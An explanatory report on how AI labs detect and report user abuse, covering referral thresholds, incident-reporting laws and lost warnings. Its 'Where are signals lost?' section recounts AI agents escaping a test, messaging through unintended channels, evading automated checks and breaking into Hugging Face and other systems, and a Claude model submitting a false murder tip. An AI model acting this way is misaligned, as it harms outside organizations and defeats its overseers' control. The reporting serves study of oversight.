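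Supporters of a legal duty sometimes compare labs to therapists. Under *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California court decision, a therapist may have to act to protect someone a patient threatens. But a therapist has met the patient, is trained to judge such threats, and usually has to act only when there is an identifiable victim. A lab has text from someone it may never have identified, although often more words than a therapist would hear from a patient in a year of appointments.

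US privacy law lets communications providers disclose a customer's messages to the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it. Canada's private-sector privacy law also has an emergency exception. These rules permit disclosure but don't require it, and they may have encouraged companies to look for imminent danger before they act.

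### Why it might do harm

Police officers normally need a judge's permission to read someone's private messages, but they don't if a chatbot company sends them the messages voluntarily. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, which a Canadian civil liberties group has republished, argues that companies would probably treat the bill's disclosure rules as encouragement to give the police sensitive conversations.

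The concern about over-reporting is reasonable. A company that fails to report a user before an attack may face lawsuits and a national scandal, but if it reports a harmless teenager, it may never hear about it again. If the law penalizes companies only for failing to report, they will protect themselves by reporting too much.

A mistaken referral can also hurt someone. According to Edelson, OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. The company had an obvious interest in defending its decision, but a visit from armed police can do serious harm, particularly when the person is suicidal or psychotic.

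People may also stop asking for help. Someone who has frightening thoughts about hurting a relative might tell a chatbot before telling a doctor, and the chatbot could direct them to a crisis line. If they believe the message could be reported to the police, they may say nothing. There is little direct evidence on how users respond to referral policies, so it's hard to know how often this would happen.

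Referrals carry a further risk in countries where the police persecute critics. A user there might write angrily about a government official without planning any violence, and a lab that applied the same low threshold for referrals worldwide could give that user's name to the police. A lab therefore needs different rules for different police forces, which a simple duty to report "threats" wouldn't provide.

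Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, has called for protection from imminent harm with "appropriate thresholds" for privacy, according to Global News. A sensible threshold would still require a threat to be credible but no longer require it to be imminent. A person who has chosen a school and is looking for a gun is dangerous even if the attack is months away. The Canadian bill's test, a reasonable suspicion of risk, could include many people who have only expressed rage, so the commission's guidelines would need to give much more specific examples.

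### How many false alarms would there be?

Any threshold for reporting users runs into the problem that attackers are very rare. Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, 100 of whom will carry out a serious attack this year. An excellent filter might catch 90% of the attackers and wrongly flag only 0.1% of everyone else. It would still flag about one million innocent users along with the 90 attackers.

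The filter catches 90 attackers. It also flags about one million (0.1%) of the other 999,999,900 users, so only about one flag in 11,000 is correct.

Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. Suppose they identify 72 of the 90 attackers and dismiss all but 1,000 of the false alarms.

| Stage | Attackers | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who uses the chatbot | 100 | 999,999,900 |
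| Flagged by the filter | 90 | About 1,000,000 |
| Referred to the police | 72 | 1,000 |

The police receive 1,072 referrals, of which 72 are right:

72 ÷ 1,072 ≈ 6.7%

About 93% of the people the lab referred were not going to attack anyone, even though the reviewers dismissed 99.9% of the false alarms. The lab also missed 28 attackers, 10 because of the filter and 18 because of the reviewers.

These figures are invented, and the share of correct referrals depends heavily on the number of attackers. With only ten attackers and everything else unchanged, less than 1% of referrals would be correct. Real filters may be better or worse, and no lab appears to publish how often its referrals are correct.

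The job is also difficult. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people discuss violence in fictional, historical, political and personal contexts. A million false alarms would involve many novelists, history students and people upset by the news.

Now suppose the lab lowers its threshold, and the reviewers refer 85 of the 90 attackers instead of 72 but also refer 20,000 other people. Only 0.4% of the people referred would be attackers. The police could stop up to 13 more attacks, but the lab would make 19,000 more mistaken referrals, or about 1,460 for each additional attacker referred.

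Whether a lower threshold is worthwhile depends largely on what the police do next. At the original threshold, a person named in a referral has about a one in 15 chance of being an attacker, compared with one in 10 million for an ordinary user. That easily justifies checking for a gun license or an earlier complaint, but not breaking down a door. Lowering the threshold makes sense only if the police have a careful first step and enough people to carry it out.

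Some of the "false" cases may also be worth finding, because a user who wasn't going to attack anyone might still be suicidal or in danger from somebody else. A crisis team could help that person more than the police could, which gives labs an option besides calling the police or doing nothing.

Reviewing the million flagged users would be a large but manageable job. At five minutes each, it would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for some 42 full-time staff. Five minutes may be enough to dismiss a student's essay on a past massacre, but the hardest cases would take far longer.

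### The long-standing duty to report child abuse material

US law already requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material as soon as reasonably possible after learning of it on their services. Reports go to the CyberTipline, a system run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Companies don't have to search for the material, but they can face large fines if they knowingly fail to report what they find.

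OpenAI says its reports may contain the material itself and information about the user and the victim. NCMEC reviews the reports and sends them to the police for investigation.

NCMEC received about 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data it had collected from outside sources to train its models.

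Most of those reports were little use to investigators. NCMEC told Bloomberg that Amazon's reports were "inactionable" because the company didn't provide details of where the images had come from. Amazon said it chose a broad filter, which produced many false positives, to avoid missing anything. That made sense for cleaning training data but was poorly suited to finding offenders or children in danger.

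The figures are also easy to misread because a report "involving AI" can concern an old photograph in a training set, a picture that a user uploaded to a chatbot, or a new image that a model created.

OpenAI submitted 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 69% more than the 75,027 it submitted in the first half of 2025. The 2026 reports covered 126,226 pieces of content. The number of offenders is unknown, because OpenAI may submit several reports about one user or one image, and it counts follow-up reports separately.

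The duty to report child abuse images probably works better than a similar duty for violent threats would. The images are illegal in themselves, and companies can recognize many known ones by their digital fingerprints. A violent message may be legal, and its meaning depends on who wrote it and why. NCMEC also gives companies one place to send reports and examines them before the police do. No similar body exists for violent threats that labs find in their users' chats.

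The Amazon case shows that a company can comply with the law and still send hundreds of thousands of reports that nobody can investigate, even when the category of illegal material is clear and the recipient is experienced. A useful rule has to specify what a report must contain as well as when a company must send one.

### Incident-reporting laws

The newest laws mostly require labs to report to regulators rather than the police. Their main purpose is to help governments learn about severe failures of powerful AI systems.

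| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents", mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophes | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, for the 24-hour reports | Yes, since January 1, 2026 |
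| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Incidents similar to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No, starts January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure or widespread violations | National market surveillance authorities | Formally since August 2, 2026, but with little practical effect yet |
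| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that signed it and have the most powerful models | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, as a voluntary code |

Two of these start dates have changed. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but legislators amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law and start it in 2027. EU lawmakers postponed the main rules for most high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they postponed the rules to August 2, 2028. Article 73 depends on the definition of a high-risk system, so it will have little to apply to until those rules start.

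The AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". This duty began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The code of practice, which companies can choose to follow to meet the duty, sets specific deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

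California defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" causes actual harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

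A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It must also involve particular behavior, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The intrusion into Hugging Face by an agent that had escaped an OpenAI evaluation, for example, wouldn't meet the third definition because it injured nobody.

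California's 24-hour rule doesn't cover a case like Tumbler Ridge. It applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent danger, and a user who describes a planned shooting to a chatbot hasn't caused such an incident. The EU rules could require a report after a death if the AI system had contributed to it, but that would be too late to warn the school.

The Digital Services Act contains the closest European equivalent to a duty to call the police. A company that hosts users' content must promptly inform the authorities if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This should cover content a user publishes through a chatbot service. It's less clear that it covers private conversations, where a lab is most likely to find a warning of such a crime.

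### Fraud, influence operations and ordinary hacking

The incident laws leave out most of the abuse in labs' threat reports. Martin lost $40,000 to scammers who used a chatbot to write letters. California's law covers theft by deception only when the AI acts without meaningful human oversight and a single incident causes more than $1 billion in damage. The scam would need more than 25,000 losses the size of Martin's to pass that amount, and even then the law would not cover it because people were directing the chatbot.

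California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents too, so Martin could write to the Office of Emergency Services, but his complaint wouldn't meet the definition of one. A fraud victim in Europe could argue that losing their savings is serious harm to property, but they would also have to show that the AI system led to the loss. That would be difficult because the scammers did part of the work themselves.

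Influence operations fit these incident laws even less well. Dark Clark, the Russian operation that set off a political dispute with a hoax about schools, killed nobody and damaged no infrastructure. The EU code requires companies to assess the risk that their models could manipulate people on a large scale, but that duty doesn't require them to report each campaign they find. OpenAI told the authorities about Dark Clark even though none of these laws clearly required it to.

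Canada's bill has a similar gap. It covers seven types of harmful content, including incitement to violence, terrorism and hatred, but not fraud or covert political influence. The police guidelines don't cover scams either, because they concern death and serious bodily harm.

Hacking falls in between. The 2025 Chinese espionage campaign probably wouldn't have met California's definition, because Anthropic described stolen data rather than deaths or a billion dollars in damage. It might have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code if European organizations were among the victims. A smaller intrusion, such as the one at the French retail chain, is harder to classify.

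Labs can still report these cases voluntarily, and legal protections cover some information sharing. But none of the four sets of rules in the table requires a lab to warn the people its user is attacking. A lab could meet its legal duty by sending a regulator a complete report within 15 days, while the retailer still didn't know that a thief was in its network.

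## Where are signals lost?

The best-documented case of lost warnings about an AI system is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by AI agents that were running on OpenAI's models and had escaped a test environment. OpenAI employees had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier, and Hugging Face contained the attack a week before OpenAI realized that its models were responsible. The case wasn't abuse, since no customer was misusing the models, but OpenAI has published dates for what its staff saw and did, which labs rarely do after a customer's crime.

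### What OpenAI saw before the attack

In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a channel that OpenAI hadn't intended for that purpose. The team also saw agents using the internet without permission.

On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Responders traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test, and they too found that the agents were exchanging messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Since the test measured hacking skill, behavior that looked like hacking may have seemed normal.

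People who spoke to Reuters said OpenAI also runs many tests at once, which makes it hard for staff to watch them closely. Paganini (2026), who summarized the Reuters report on the website Security Affairs, notes that OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" without specifying them.

On July 4, the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. Responders found the next day that someone had taken control of the service, so they shut it down and rebuilt it. On July 6, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet again by July 8.

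Information about the software flaw reached the right company within about a day. A program's maker is easy to identify, and security teams are used to reporting flaws to it. The observations about the agents' behavior were not passed on as well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders of the July 5 response weren't aware of the agents' message exchange or its significance, even though two groups of employees had already seen the exchange.

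In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI conceded that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also committed to rules, which it is now writing, on which kinds of model behavior staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who can stop a test or decide to notify an affected company.

The account of May and June comes from OpenAI alone. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior, but they focused on July 7 to 13 and did not review the earlier incidents or OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI's account is fairly credible because it makes the company look careless, but an outside investigator might have found more warnings or learned why the first warnings went no further. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder.

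### Two companies with half the evidence each

The agents attacked Hugging Face's systems from Saturday, July 11, to Monday, July 13. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses AI to sort alerts, detected the intrusion, and the company's staff contained it. They could tell that an AI agent system had carried out the attack but not which model it used. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it could have been a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download.

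Hugging Face therefore didn't know which lab to contact, or whether any lab had records of the attack. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published its disclosure on July 16, advising users to replace their access tokens.

The post prompted OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, to ask on July 17 whether the attack had affected its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this contact on July 16, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. Either way, the two companies were in touch several days before they connected the attack to OpenAI. They were discussing whether OpenAI was a victim, so they had no obvious reason to compare traces of the attacker.

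On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about agents attacking the company's own systems. Nothing at the time linked this activity to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to disable them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after a break-in to its own systems. It had also found the network name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI announced its responsibility on July 21.

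A few matching strings of text settled a question that had been open for a week. They worked as indicators of compromise because both companies had them in their records. But the comparison happened partly by luck, because the July 19 alert concerned activity that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, the company might have taken much longer to find the credentials.

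Hugging Face also wanted an AI model to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the commercial models its staff tried first refused. The logs contained real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish a victim's investigators from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. A small company without suitable hardware or staff might have had to send a much vaguer report, or none. The blocked requests also contained direct evidence of a recent attack, and a provider could have followed up on it if its filter had sent the requests to a person.

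In a July 28 update, OpenAI (2026) said that its agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and that it was notifying the services' owners. Outsiders still have more technical detail from Hugging Face than from OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that Hugging Face's later report contains code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's is almost entirely text.

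Reporting laws may not have filled the gap. In the EU, labs must report serious incidents once they have put a model on the market, but the model mainly responsible was for internal research only, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, played a smaller part, so the duty may still have applied. In the United States, two members of Congress cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. But the bill would require reports only of events outside "structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, which could exclude the incident.

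Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states have asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. State officials may learn more about who knew what in May and June, but their demands came too late to help Hugging Face.

### Which lessons apply to customers' abuse?

Hugging Face was in much the same position as Martin, although it had far better evidence. It knew what the attacker had done but not which company's model was involved. A hospital or shop that finds an AI-driven intruder in its network will usually have the same problem, whether the agent has escaped from a test or a criminal is using it.

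The problems inside OpenAI could also arise in an abuse case. A fraud team might ban an account for writing fake investment pitches without knowing that a security team had seen the same person testing stolen passwords. Each team could reasonably decide its own evidence was too weak to justify a warning. In the Hugging Face case, the May observation and the June alert would probably have looked more serious to someone who had seen both.

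Account bans can fail in the same way as the clean-up in early July. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and removed the agents' access, but the agents found another way out within two days of the repair. Similarly, a banned scammer can open a new account. In both cases, the lab has closed one route without establishing who was using it, what they wanted or where else they might try.

OpenAI owned the agents, could read their records, and could stop the test without cutting off a paying customer. A lab doesn't have the same powers when a customer is responsible, and it may not have the conversations or the abuser's real identity. OpenAI's investigation on July 20 took a day, but a similar one could take weeks if several companies had to search their records and agree on what to share.

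The case is also a poor measure of how well OpenAI monitors customers, because the company had turned off some safeguards to test the models' full abilities. It says the safeguards on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. According to The Next Web, METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated checks but put less effort into avoiding people. Human criminals may be harder to catch in this respect, because those who fear arrest have more reason to hide from human investigators.

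The incident also involved no suspect to refer to the police. OpenAI had to admit its own mistake, but it didn't have to decide whether to give a customer's name and private messages to an investigator. The incident therefore offers little evidence about when labs should make referrals.

### A false tip about a murder

The other July 2026 case with well-documented dates began when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, Claude submitted a tip through the site's form, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page.

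Anthropic found Claude's false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder on September 28, 72 days after Claude submitted it, and told the police nine days later, on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't forbidden filling in forms.

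The nine days are harder to excuse than the 72. Anthropic may have spent them checking what had happened, but the police needed to know the tip was false, even if nobody could yet explain why Claude had sent it. A short message on September 28 would have let them find the tip and disregard it.

The tip did no known damage to the murder investigation. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), police searched the website's records and found the tip marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to detectives. Officials didn't explain how it got that label. The classification was correct, but because of it, nobody asked who had sent the message or whether the same sender had written to other police departments.

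Like the Hugging Face incident, this was a lab's mistake rather than a customer's abuse. But someone could send false tips deliberately, and to the police, a single deliberate one would look the same as one sent by mistake. Large numbers of false tips could hide real witnesses' messages. The Chinese operators described earlier claimed to have flooded platforms with false complaints in a similar way. A stricter spam filter would reduce the workload but might also discard a true tip in a murder case.

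The tip was one of several unintended actions on real websites described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic withheld the organizations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. This seems a sensible compromise if the agencies privately received more detail than the public did. But outsiders can't check whether they did, or whether each agency learned enough to search its own records.

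### Nine places where signals are lost

The table combines these two cases with others from earlier sections. "Good" evidence means that someone directly involved has confirmed the loss, not that such losses are common.

| Loss | Usual cause | Documented example | What an outsider could measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never noticed | Nobody searches the right records | Anthropic found a January 2026 intrusion by Claude only in August | Old cases that turn up in a second search | Partial |
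| Noticed, but not recognized as AI abuse | It looks like spam or an ordinary crime | The Philadelphia tip | Closed cases that turn out to involve AI when someone rechecks a sample | Partial |
| No known recipient | The victim can't identify the model | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Days between the victim's discovery and the lab's | Good |
| Stuck inside one team | No rule on what to pass on, or to whom | OpenAI's observations in May | Days between the first sighting and the first company-wide response | Good |
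| Judged below a threshold | Staff assess each signal separately, or apply too strict a test | OpenAI's alert on June 27 | Share of closed alerts that staff later reopen | Good |
| Blocked by legal caution | Fear of lawsuits or regulators | Industries that discussed less with the government after CIPAC closed | Warnings shared before and after legal protection lapses | Mostly inferred |
| Sent without usable detail | The sender lacks the detail, or the form doesn't ask for it | Amazon's 2025 reports of child abuse images | Share of reports that the recipient can't investigate | Good |
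| Sent but not acted on | Too few staff, or no one responsible | CCDH's test, in which 19 of 20 reports got no reply | Whether reported content stays online | Mostly inferred |
| Not linked to a returning offender | A new account looks like a new person | The Tumbler Ridge user's second ChatGPT account | Banned users later found on new accounts, and how long they went unnoticed | Good |

Signals can be lost at several points in the same case. Hugging Face didn't know which lab to contact, and OpenAI had already missed two chances to recognize the danger. Even if Hugging Face had written to every major lab on July 13, OpenAI might have sent the message to a team that knew nothing about the agents' behavior in May.

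Outsiders could calculate some of these measures if companies published a few more dates. Seven days passed between containment of the Hugging Face intrusion and OpenAI's discovery, and the total for the Philadelphia tip was 81 days. A lab could publish the same figure for each abuse case without identifying the customer or revealing how it detected the abuse. Averages could mislead, however, because a lab that starts finding older cases will appear to have become slower.

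### Where the evidence is weak

There is little evidence that legal caution stops companies from sharing warnings about AI abuse, although they often mention it. The industry representatives who complained about the loss of CIPAC, the council for private security talks, didn't describe any such warning that a lawyer had blocked. A case like that would be hard to find, since a company that stays silent on legal advice is unlikely to announce it.

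The two lapses of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act are a better test of the claim. An industry exchange could count the warnings its members sent in the weeks before, during and after each lapse. A sharp fall followed by a recovery would suggest that legal worries reduce sharing, especially if the number of attacks had stayed about the same. If the count barely changed, companies might have been using the law as an excuse, or their lawyers might have expected Congress to renew it.

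CCDH's test of OpenAI's reporting form measured only OpenAI's replies. The group had reported answers that ChatGPT gave in the group's own account, so it couldn't see whether OpenAI had changed anything in response. A tester could learn more by reporting a conversation published through a shared link and checking whether the link still worked a week later. The conversation would have to contain a real violation; otherwise, the link might stay up because the reviewer found nothing wrong.

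People probably fail to recognize AI abuse much more often than the single example suggests. Martin had no reason to suspect a chatbot, and the owner of a stolen API key may mistake an unusually high bill for an accounting error. This is an inference from how these crimes work. To measure how often it happens, police could take a few hundred closed fraud cases and ask labs to search their prompt logs for the scam sites' addresses, provided the labs still had them.

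Even the well-supported examples are unrepresentative. Several involve OpenAI, partly because it published a detailed report on one incident and faced a public inquiry into another. A lab that published nothing would provide no examples, even if it lost far more signals. The table therefore can't show which kind of loss is most common or which company handles signals best.

### How to estimate what nobody noticed

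The known examples of "never noticed" are cases that someone noticed late, because a signal that nobody recorded leaves no case to study. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one such case. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems. It disclosed them on July 30. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff discovered transcripts that the search had missed, including one that recorded a fourth break-in, from January.

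Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This second search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

The result is reassuring but not conclusive. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it designed the wider search, so finding them again was a fairly easy test. The first scan could also have excluded a transcript with unusual signs of internet access. The search covered records of Anthropic's own tests, which it had kept and could read. No lab could run the same search on customer conversations it had deleted or never received.

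When two searches are independent, their overlap gives a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose a lab finds 60 abusive accounts in a month's logs, and outside reviewers searching the same logs by a different method find 40, 10 of which the lab had also found.

The lab had therefore found 10 of the reviewers' 40 accounts, or 25%. If it found the same share of all abusive accounts, the total would be:

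60 ÷ 0.25 = 240

The two searches together found 90 different accounts (60 + 40 − 10), so about 150 would have escaped both.

These numbers are invented, and the method depends on assumptions that often don't hold for abuse. Both searches can easily catch careless scammers and may miss skilled ones, so their results overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate of the total comes out too low. Reviewers also have to agree on what counts as abuse, since one might flag a novelist's account that the other would rightly leave alone. Even so, a rough minimum would be more informative than the number of banned accounts.

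Searching a lab's logs can't reveal how many signals never reached a computer. Martin, for example, might have had doubts about Elena in the second week and told only his brother. Researchers could survey fraud victims, asking when they first became suspicious, whom they told, and why they didn't tell anyone else. The answers would show how many victims shared their suspicions only in private, though not whether the scammers had used AI.

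## Who bears the costs of reporting, and of silence?

Abuse cost Martin $40,000, and he probably won't get any of it back, since US banks generally don't have to refund a transfer that the customer authorized. Banks and platforms also pay for fraud teams, and the owners of stolen API keys are billed for someone else's prompts. Reporting takes the time of everyone who fills in, sorts, checks or acts on a report. When a lab saves staff time by not investigating a scammer, the scammer's next victim loses money.

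### What AI-related fraud costs

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025, with losses of about $893 million, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). These were about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The average loss was just under $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. People aged 60 or over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but lost 39% of the money.

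The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI. This leaves out victims like Martin, who never suspected a chatbot. Only 626 of the 23,159 complaints about romance and similar scams (2.7%) mentioned AI, but every scam insider Gressel and colleagues asked about AI reported using ChatGPT at work. The definition could also include crimes in which nobody used AI, such as a scam that promises profits from a nonexistent AI trading program. The $893 million is therefore the total of losses in complaints that mentioned AI, and the true cost of AI-enabled fraud could be much higher.

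The loss figures are incomplete. Sixteen ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and their recorded losses totaled $0. The FBI normally leaves lost business, wages and repairs out of its ransomware figures, so a hospital that closed for a week could be recorded as having lost nothing.

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, has tried to correct for unreported crimes. It put the cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both this estimate and the group's estimate for all online crime are about seven times the FBI's figures, so the group seems to have assumed that victims of AI-enabled fraud report at the same rate as other victims of online crime. Even if that's right, the correction doesn't account for victims who complained to the FBI without knowing that AI was involved.

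### Who pays for a stolen key?

Losses from stolen AI keys are easier to measure because they appear on a bill. Security companies call this crime LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMjacking* (2026) describes victims with fraudulent cloud charges of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Some attacks have cost more than $100,000 a day, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026).

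| Owner of the key | Unauthorized use | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| METR, the AI safety group | About $600,000 in three weeks | The lab that had given METR free credits |
| A Japanese company | About $128,000 | Not stated |
| Three developers in Mexico | About $82,000 in two days | Unknown; Google had offered no reduction when the case became public |
| A company with a key from 2018 | About $19,500 | Google approved a credit but was slow to process it |
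| A developer working alone | $15,400 | Not stated |
| A developer who went to the press | $10,138 | Google, after first refusing |
| The maker of a small app | $213 | No refund when the developer wrote about it |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* explains that the $600,000 was the credits' market value, so METR didn't lose that money. The Mexican firm had no such protection. It usually spent about $180 a month, according to Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*.

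Some of the owners had followed Google's advice. Google had told developers they could put keys for services such as Maps in public apps, and some of those keys later gave access to Gemini as well. TechRadar's *$15k bill destroyed a solo developer's startup* reports this explanation from the security company CloudSek. It also covers the Japanese case and that of the lone developer, who disabled the key within minutes of a billing alert. By then the charges had reached $15,400, because Google's billing system lagged behind actual use.

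Refunds seem to depend partly on persistence and publicity. Google told one developer it had found no evidence of fraud, then reimbursed him and another customer after The Register published *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar*. In a forum thread, *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, a customer reported that Google had approved a credit on August 24 but hadn't processed it by September 10. The $213 charge comes from another forum post, *Gemini API Billing Spike ($213)*, whose writer said Google had confirmed the unauthorized use. People who get a quick refund have little reason to post about it, so these cases don't show how often Google gives refunds.

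If the owner of a stolen API key pays the bill, the company running the model earns money from the thief's requests and has less reason to spend money on stopping them.

### The work of filing and checking reports

Nobody appears to have measured how long researchers spend reporting the same flaw to different companies, but the forms that Longpre and colleagues compared give a rough idea. A researcher who reported one flaw to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, to Anthropic through HackerOne, to Google and to CERT would have to fill in at least 30 fields (4 + 5 + 8 + 13). A salaried researcher can treat this as part of the job, but a student doing it in the evening may give up after the first form.

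Labs' costs are even harder to estimate, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to publish how many people investigate abuse. OpenAI reportedly had a dozen people review the account in the Tumbler Ridge case. A lab couldn't do that for every suspicious account, so it has to rely on software and quick decisions for most.

### When AI makes reports cheap to write

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, have more experience than most people of how AI changes the effort involved in reporting. Curl has perhaps 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a security team of seven people who received three or four reports a week and took anywhere from hours to several days to assess each one.

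From 2019, the curl project ran a bug bounty that paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In earlier years, over 15% of reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, so the team had to read more than 20 reports to find one, instead of six or seven. AI had written many of the bad ones. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Daniel Stenberg (2026), who founded curl and is still one of its lead developers, gives the example of a report that described a function that didn't exist and a crash that never happened.

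The project ended the bounty on January 31, 2026. Stenberg hoped that people would stop reporting invented problems if they weren't paid. He also blamed human reporters who exaggerated their findings and argued about them instead of helping with a fix.

Maintainers still had a lot of work after the false reports went away. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to 15% or 16%, while the number of reports had roughly doubled from 2025. Maintainers of Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and many other projects told him they saw the same trend. Better AI models were probably a major reason for the improvement, so the end of the bounty doesn't explain all of it. In October, he wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had been "practically gone" since spring and that a high volume of accurate ones was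 much harder to handle.

That same month, the project received about ten new reports a day for several days, according to Stenberg's weekly email of October 24, 2026. If each took only four hours to handle, ten a day would mean 280 hours of work a week, enough for seven people working full time.

The team has tried to reduce the load in two ways. It refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts, according to LWN.net's *Stenberg: curl summer of bliss*. Since October 26, it has handled minor vulnerabilities in public so that more people can help. Stenberg (2026) admits in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them.

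Labs now send reports too. On November 5, a free scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities in a single email, after the project had asked for the scan. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the reports came with programs that reproduce each problem and, in many cases, a suggested patch. These additions move some of the work back to the sender.

Abuse reports may not multiply as quickly as bug reports, since nobody can produce fraud complaints by scanning public code. But they could be harder to check. Curl's maintainers can run the code and see whether it crashes, while a lab that receives a convincing fake screenshot of a chat may have no similar way to test it.

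### Users banned by mistake

Bans also harm some innocent users. A novelist might lose a year of notes because a murder scene was mistaken for a real plan, and a small company might lose its main product because one of its customers was a scammer. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. If only one in a thousand of those bans was a mistake, 11,400 accounts were wrongly closed. Many of the banned accounts were probably mass-produced fakes, so the number of people affected could be far lower.

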